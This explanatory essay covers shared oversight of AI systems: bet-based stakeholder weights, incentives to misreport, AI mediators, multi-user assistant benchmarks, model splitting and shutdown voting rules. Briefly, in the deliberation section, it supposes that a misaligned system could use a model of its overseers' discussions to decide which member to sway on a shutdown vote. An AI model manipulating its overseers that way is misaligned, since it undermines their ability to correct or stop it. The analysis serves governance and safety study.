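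Suppose the company and the ministry start with weights of 0.5 each, and the company gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 while the ministry gives it 0.2. If the summer is dry, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the company and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the ministry. Dividing both by their sum, which changes no decision, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A wet summer would reverse them. If the company again gives a probability of 0.8 to what happens and the ministry gives it 0.2, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

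The calculation is Bayesian updating, and the proof shows why. In the proof, an imaginary coin toss decides, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, which overseer's view of the world is true. A plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best plan for this gamble, and anyone following it would update those probabilities as evidence came in.

Critch and Russell illustrate the gain with a robot that serves a cake to its owners, Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the color, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can give both of them 27. Critch and Russell think such gains could persuade rival nations to share a system instead of racing to build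 their own, which is the aim of Objective 7.2.

### After the bet has settled

The plan is in effect a bet that one of them loses. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would rather have split it. Critch and Russell note that their plans help only if the stakeholders stay "willing to uphold the contract" once the bets have settled, and they leave the case where stakeholders keep some control over the running system for later work. Members of an operating committee normally keep such control, and an overseer who can stop the system (Direction 25) can refuse to honor a lost bet. If Alice and Bob could each walk away with something worth 10, the plan would have to leave the loser at least 10. The bet would then be smaller, and they could not both expect 27 from it.

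A loser who cannot leave may still have a complaint about fairness. The bet looks good to both sides only because they disagree about the cake's color. For any single probability p that the cake is red, the bet gives Alice 30p on average and Bob 30(1 − p), for a total of 30, while splitting gives 40. An onlooker with any consistent opinion about the color would therefore prefer the split, if she counts Alice and Bob equally. Adults may gamble with their own cake, but the consumer body on the grid committee would be gambling with the electricity of households that never agreed to the odds. One remedy is to limit how much any person or group can be harmed. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total welfare under such a limit, though their method takes the stakeholders' preferences as known and does not deal with conflicting beliefs.

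Shifting weights can also undo the protection that Objective 7.3 is meant to provide. A committee with equal weights declines the earlier gamble, which leaves Group 1 ahead by 1 unit and Group 2 behind by 2. But if winning a bet about the weather has since raised Group 1's weight to 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the system takes the gamble despite the risk to Group 2.

Critch and Krueger worry that if a system can plan around factual disagreements, people will have less reason to settle them, and their beliefs will slowly become less accurate. Critch and Russell's rule partly addresses this, because bad predictors lose influence. But the rule also rewards people for leaving others' mistakes uncorrected. If Alice convinced Bob that the cake was probably red, their weights would stay equal, the robot would split the cake, and she would expect 20 instead of 27. A committee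 that uses both directions should therefore finish the moderation before it negotiates the plan, and even then its members will have something to gain by withholding evidence.

### Reasons to misreport

Critch and Russell assume that the stakeholders' beliefs are common knowledge when they adopt the plan. If the system has to ask for those beliefs, a stakeholder can gain by lying. Suppose Alice reports a 50% chance that the cake is red, while Bob honestly reports 10%. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, which is high enough that the robot splits the cake. Alice actually believes red is 90% likely, so she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than if they had never bet.

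Lying about preferences is the better-studied problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that serves several people and has to learn what they want by watching them. Each person has a reason to act as if they cared more than they do. There is no general cure for this. Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences at all, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. A second paper (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a fast algorithm for finding the exaggeration that benefits a person most under a common learning method.

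One way to make honest reporting each stakeholder's best strategy, whatever the others report, is to use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each stakeholder for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose the company values plan A at 6, while the consumer body values plan B at 5 and the ministry values B at 3. Plan B wins by 8 to 6. If the company claimed that A was worth 9 to it, A would win, but the company would owe the 8 that the others lost, for a plan worth only 6 to it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) extends such payments to groups that jointly train one language model. The payments assume that stakeholders can express what they want in money and are able to pay, which is more plausible for two utilities than for a consumer body, let alone for rival states.

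In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues propose a "collegial" arrangement, in which people first do some of the work themselves, for real rewards, and the robot learns from what they do. Anyone who pretends to have different preferences then has to live with the direct consequences. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when these consequences matter as much as the robot's later choice. On the grid, each overseer might run the dispatch for its own customers for a month before the shared system takes over. This would not help with tasks that people cannot do themselves or cannot safely practice.

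Recent work has mostly made the trade-off more precise. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied the usual way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of outputs. They proved that a single strategic participant can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that, with k participants, any method that makes honesty optimal for everyone achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare in the worst case, which is a quarter for the grid's four overseers.

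Their compromise is to take the median of people's estimated preferences. If three overseers' weights on some feature are 2, 3 and 7, and the third pretends theirs is 100, the average jumps from 4 to 35 while the median stays at 3. This makes lying nearly useless, provided the system can adjust each feature independently. But part of the method's error shrinks only as the number of participants grows, so it suits large groups better than a committee of four.

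Wojtowicz and colleagues get exact honesty by having participants report only which option they prefer on each question the system might face, then deciding each question by vote. Nobody reports how much they care, so nobody can exaggerate, but three overseers with a mild preference outvote one whose hospitals depend on the answer. The proof also assumes that welfare adds up across separate questions. That assumption fails on a grid where cutting off one district may spare another. Under their other honest rule, the system obeys one participant chosen by lot. They show that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, but few institutions would give up their own system for a one-in-four chance of controlling the shared one.

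None of these rules addresses the embarrassment of telling the truth. Critch and Krueger expect stakeholders to fear upsetting one another or having others exploit the confusions they admit. They suggest letting people confide only in the AI system, with mathematical privacy guarantees, and concede that this would require a high level of trust. They also warn that planning tools, like moderation tools, could manipulate people in ways they would not endorse. A system that knew what every overseer had confided would be well placed to do this.

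## Experiments and trials of shared oversight

Direction 22 in ARCHES, modeling human committee deliberation, would help a shared system model how its overseers argue as well as what each of them wants. Committees give short instructions that leave some cases open. If the grid committee orders the dispatch system to protect vulnerable customers in a heat wave, for example, it may be unclear whether a care home with its own generator counts. Critch and Krueger want the system to be able to estimate what the members would have decided in a much longer meeting, instead of asking them to meet every time. They also want it to predict what happens when one member considers leaving to build a rival system, and how much risk the committee would accept after a closer look. Electing a single delegate to give the orders does not remove the problem, because what the delegate means still depends on the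 committee she represents.

In their method, the designers assume that the members behave like some existing model of interacting agents, fit the model's parameters to the committee's observed behavior, and use the fitted model to predict its later opinions. On the grid, the model might give each overseer a preference between cheap and reliable power, and a degree of influence on each topic. Records of past meetings might then show that the ministry usually prevails on hospitals and the company on maintenance, which would let the designers guess the committee's opinion about the care home. The choice of model matters a lot, because members with one shared goal resemble a team, while members with different goals resemble negotiators. In 2020, Critch and Krueger found little work on formal models of spoken negotiation among more than two agents.

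To fit such a model, the system has to see the committee deliberate, which Direction 21 is meant to prevent. Critch and Krueger call the conflict a "meta-problem" and leave it unresolved. The committee could compromise by showing the system the minutes of routine decisions and withholding every discussion of the system itself. But a good model of how the members persuade one another about maintenance would also help predict their votes on a shutdown, and a misaligned system could use it to work out which member to influence.

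### An AI mediator for human groups

The largest experiment close to this direction tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In small groups, usually of five, participants privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted candidate group statements. A second model used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a simulated ranked-choice election selected the winners. The participants then ranked the winning statements themselves, privately criticized the top one and received revised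 versions.

The second model is a simple case of the three-step method, because the researchers fitted it to people's past rankings and used it to predict new ones. But it predicts individual votes without modeling how people change one another's minds in a discussion.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and because the human mediators were amateurs, the result is little evidence of how it would compare with professionals.

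The effect on agreement matters more for a committee. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the two sides' shares of the group, so a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Mediation raised agreement by about 8 points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears each person privately and then proposes a text. If so, a committee that distrusts AI mediators could get much of the benefit from a human one, though a person would take minutes rather than seconds.

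The machine gave minority opinions weight at least in proportion to their numbers. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. But the machine cannot check facts, and its designers trained it to maximize endorsement, so it comes close to the service that Critch and Krueger feared, one that promotes agreement more than truth. This does limited harm when the question is the voting age, but when the question is whether a transmission line will fail, four overseers can endorse the same well-written statement and all be wrong. The experiment therefore supports using AI to find plans that people can accept (Direction 24) more than using it to settle factual disputes (Direction 23).

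The same team repeated the result in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the British population, which met three times. Independent replications are hard to find. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that there has been "relatively little empirical work" on how well language models support deliberation. They also explain that the machine counts only rankings so that people gain less by exaggerating.

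Critics have mostly objected to the goal rather than the statistical results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two objections from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of good discussion, so a machine that optimizes for consensus may work against the deliberation he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. This objection has practical importance for an operating committee, whose members may have to trust each other in an emergency. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation gives people less chance to build such relationships.

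*Habermolt* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It argues that mediated deliberation still requires participants to read, write and come back, so it has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This could help when thousands of people take part. Four overseers need it less, and an overseer who sends a representative will learn less about the system she is supposed to oversee.

None of these studies involved the actual overseers of an AI system. The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were members of the public discussing national politics, and nothing they agreed on took effect.

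### One assistant, several users

Other research tests the shared system itself. Most assistants are still designed for one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains that standard chat formats have a single "user" role, and that developers train models to satisfy whoever fills it. If four overseers write to such a model, it usually receives their messages as one text with names attached.

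*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three tasks that involve several users. In the first, users gave conflicting orders, as when a chief executive halts a project that an engineer wants to continue, and the model had to obey the higher-ranking user. In the second, the model had to protect confidential information, such as a salary database, from people who falsely claimed permission. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting for people who revealed their availability piece by piece.

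Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. Claude-Haiku-4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.6-Sol's from 94.2% to 86.8%. Secrets also leaked more as conversations went on, with Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score dropping from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who had permission. The best scheduler, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. These weaknesses may not last, since scheduling scores rose from 32.2% for Claude-3.5-Haiku to 69.4% for the newer Claude-Sonnet-5.

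The conflicts in the first task have a right answer because one user outranks the other, whereas the members of the grid committee have equal rank. This limit of the design will remain even when newer models are tested. Yang and colleagues leave the question of how to weigh equal users' preferences to future work. Their users were also artificial, and in two of the tasks another language model played them.

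Privacy is a particular concern because overseers might confide only in the AI system, as suggested earlier. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, placed assistants in 562 synthetic workplace chats, with teams of 20, and checked whether their replies revealed a user's private information. They compared each group chat with a version in which only one colleague would see the reply. Six of the seven models did worse in groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 9.9% of one-to-one cases and 23.5% of group cases, and GPT-5.5 in 14.2% and 26.7%.

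The assistants in this test each spoke for one user. A system serving a committee would have more to keep track of. If each of four overseers confides five facts, and the system must keep each fact from the other three, there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible leaks. If each has an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Storing each overseer's confidences separately, behind access checks that the model cannot override, would be safer than instructing the model to keep them secret. Yang and colleagues also recommend authorization checks outside the model.

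### Sharing the power to run a system

Overseers who cannot fully rely on a system to obey them may want direct control over it, which Direction 25, shareable execution control, aims to provide. Critch and Krueger imagine two institutes that worry about each other's plans, and each grants the other some control over its own use of a technology.

The simplest version is a program that starts only after several people have entered their passwords. It works as long as nobody has a complete copy of the model, because anyone who does can remove the password check.

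Secure multi-party computation offers stronger protection by splitting every number in a calculation among several parties. Suppose three overseers want to store the number 7. They use arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, and hold the shares 45, 81 and 81, which add up to 207 and so to 07. No single share reveals anything about the 7. They store a 5 in the same way as 12, 60 and 33. To add the two numbers, each overseer adds their own two shares, giving 57, 41 and 14. These sum to 112, or 12, and nobody has seen the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the parties must exchange messages, and a neural network performs an enormous number of multiplications. In 2018, each multiplication took at least 24 times as much computation as usual with this method, and more than 1,000 times as much with homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers.

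*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a method with less overhead, which divides the network between the parties. The company might hold the first layer and the ministry the rest. The company runs the data through its layer and sends the result to the ministry, which finishes the calculation. In training, the ministry also sends back the corrections the company needs to adjust its layer. Neither can run or train the model alone, and the split adds little overhead.

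The weakness is that one party might rebuild the part of the network that the other holds. To measure this risk, Martic and colleagues trained a network, wiped one part of it, and retrained it until it performed as well as before. They expressed the retraining needed as a fraction of the original training, so 1 means that rebuilding the part takes as much training as starting from scratch. They assumed a strong attacker who has all the training data (or the simulator) and everything except the missing part.

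For two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 35% to 45% of the original training. Partial recovery took much less training. ResNet50 got 80% of the way from its untrained error rate to its best one with at most about a tenth of the training it had first needed to reach that level.

Game-playing agents were generally harder to rebuild. An agent called Rainbow, which plays Atari games, needed about 70%. A wiped agent plays badly, so it has to rediscover the situations it can learn from. When the attacker also had the trained agent's recorded experience, the figure fell to between about 40% and 50%. A dispatch system resembles these agents in this respect, and a utility company that keeps years of operating logs would have the records that make the theft easier.

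The size of the missing part had very little effect on how much training it took to replace. In another Atari agent, A3C, replacing the first layer, which has only 8,192 parameters (adjustable numbers), took about two thirds of the original training, while replacing the largest layer, which has nearly 1.2 million, took about one third. This may be because everything later in the network depends on the first layer, though the pattern was much weaker in Rainbow and AlexNet. An overseer negotiating for a share of a model should therefore consider which layers the share contains before considering its number of parameters.

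All these figures are upper bounds, since Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining. A real partner would also have seen the signals passing between the two halves and could train a replacement to imitate them. Even if retraining did cost 40% as much as the original training, that would protect some partners better than others. If the original training cost $100 million, the company might find $40 million to get rid of the ministry, while the consumer body could never afford to do the same to the company.

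Progress since then seems to have been slow, and in 2024 Direction 25 was mostly a proposal for large models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that little work had been done on model splitting and still asked for demonstrations of shared governance through multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption. It called another option, computing inside a protected area of a chip, hypothetical for this purpose.

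### Who may stop it

If a system needs every stakeholder's consent to run, as with joint passwords and split models, any one of them can shut it down. Critch and Krueger mention this arrangement and also its opposite, in which a shutdown needs everyone's agreement.

Invented numbers for the grid committee illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of the four overseers, judging independently, has a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger and a 2% chance in any month of seeing one that isn't there.

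| Votes needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a needless shutdown in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 7.8% |
| Two | 82% | 0.23% |
| Three | 48% | 0.003% |
| Four | 13% | 0.00002% |

Requiring a unanimous vote for shutdown gives almost no protection here. Letting any one overseer shut the system down catches almost every danger, but over a year it carries a 62% chance of at least one needless shutdown. Requiring two votes gives up some protection and nearly eliminates needless shutdowns. But overseers who read the same faulty explanation will make the same mistakes, so a second vote would help real committees less than it does in the table.

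An overseer with the right to stop a shared system could threaten a blackout to win an unrelated argument, or an intruder could steal the access. Critch and Krueger would reserve the right for secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable. Who may revoke it matters, because if three members can take the right away from the fourth, she has it only for as long as they don't mind her using it. Critch and Krueger also see the danger of abuse as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. A dispatch system that hands the grid over to human operators when it stops is much safer to share than one that leaves the grid without power, and it makes a unilateral right to stop the system easier to defend.

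### What rival companies have exchanged

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to collaborative governance has been cooperation between companies that each own their own systems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This was an exchange of information in the ARCHES sense, and a fairly reliable one, because a rival has little reason to overlook faults. The companies did not commit to act on the results, and neither gained a vote on how the other trained or ran its models, so the exchange fell far short of even the reciprocal control of the two imagined institutes.

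Commitments are harder, partly for a legal reason. Critch and Krueger foresaw that sharing control might be difficult under "the letter and spirit of antitrust laws". On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), they argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them are giving subscribers less for their money.

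The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. But the complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which employees of several leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the employees are right, competition discourages companies from taking this lawful course, and this is the same race that Objective 7.2 is meant to avoid.

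A complaint is only an allegation, and a court may find that four public statements do not amount to an agreement. But the less binding the statements were, the less anyone can rely on them, and collaborative governance needs reliable commitments. Inspections and penalties would have made the companies' promises more useful for public safety, but would also have made them look much more like a contract between competitors.

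Amodei had anticipated the problem. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), which carried the same agency's story, he asked the American government to mediate the talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for one, but President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

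A waiver limited to conversations might be enough for exchanges of safety information, which need not restrict what anyone sells. It would give less assurance to rivals who want to make binding agreements with one another. The slowdown would have left each company in sole charge of its own models, so it was an attempt to coordinate several systems, and the lawsuit does not directly test joint control of one. Two utilities that ran a common dispatch system would face a similar suspicion about prices. Their legal position would probably be safer if a statute had created their committee and given the energy ministry a seat, since the plaintiffs in California object to private agreements but accept that companies may go to the government.
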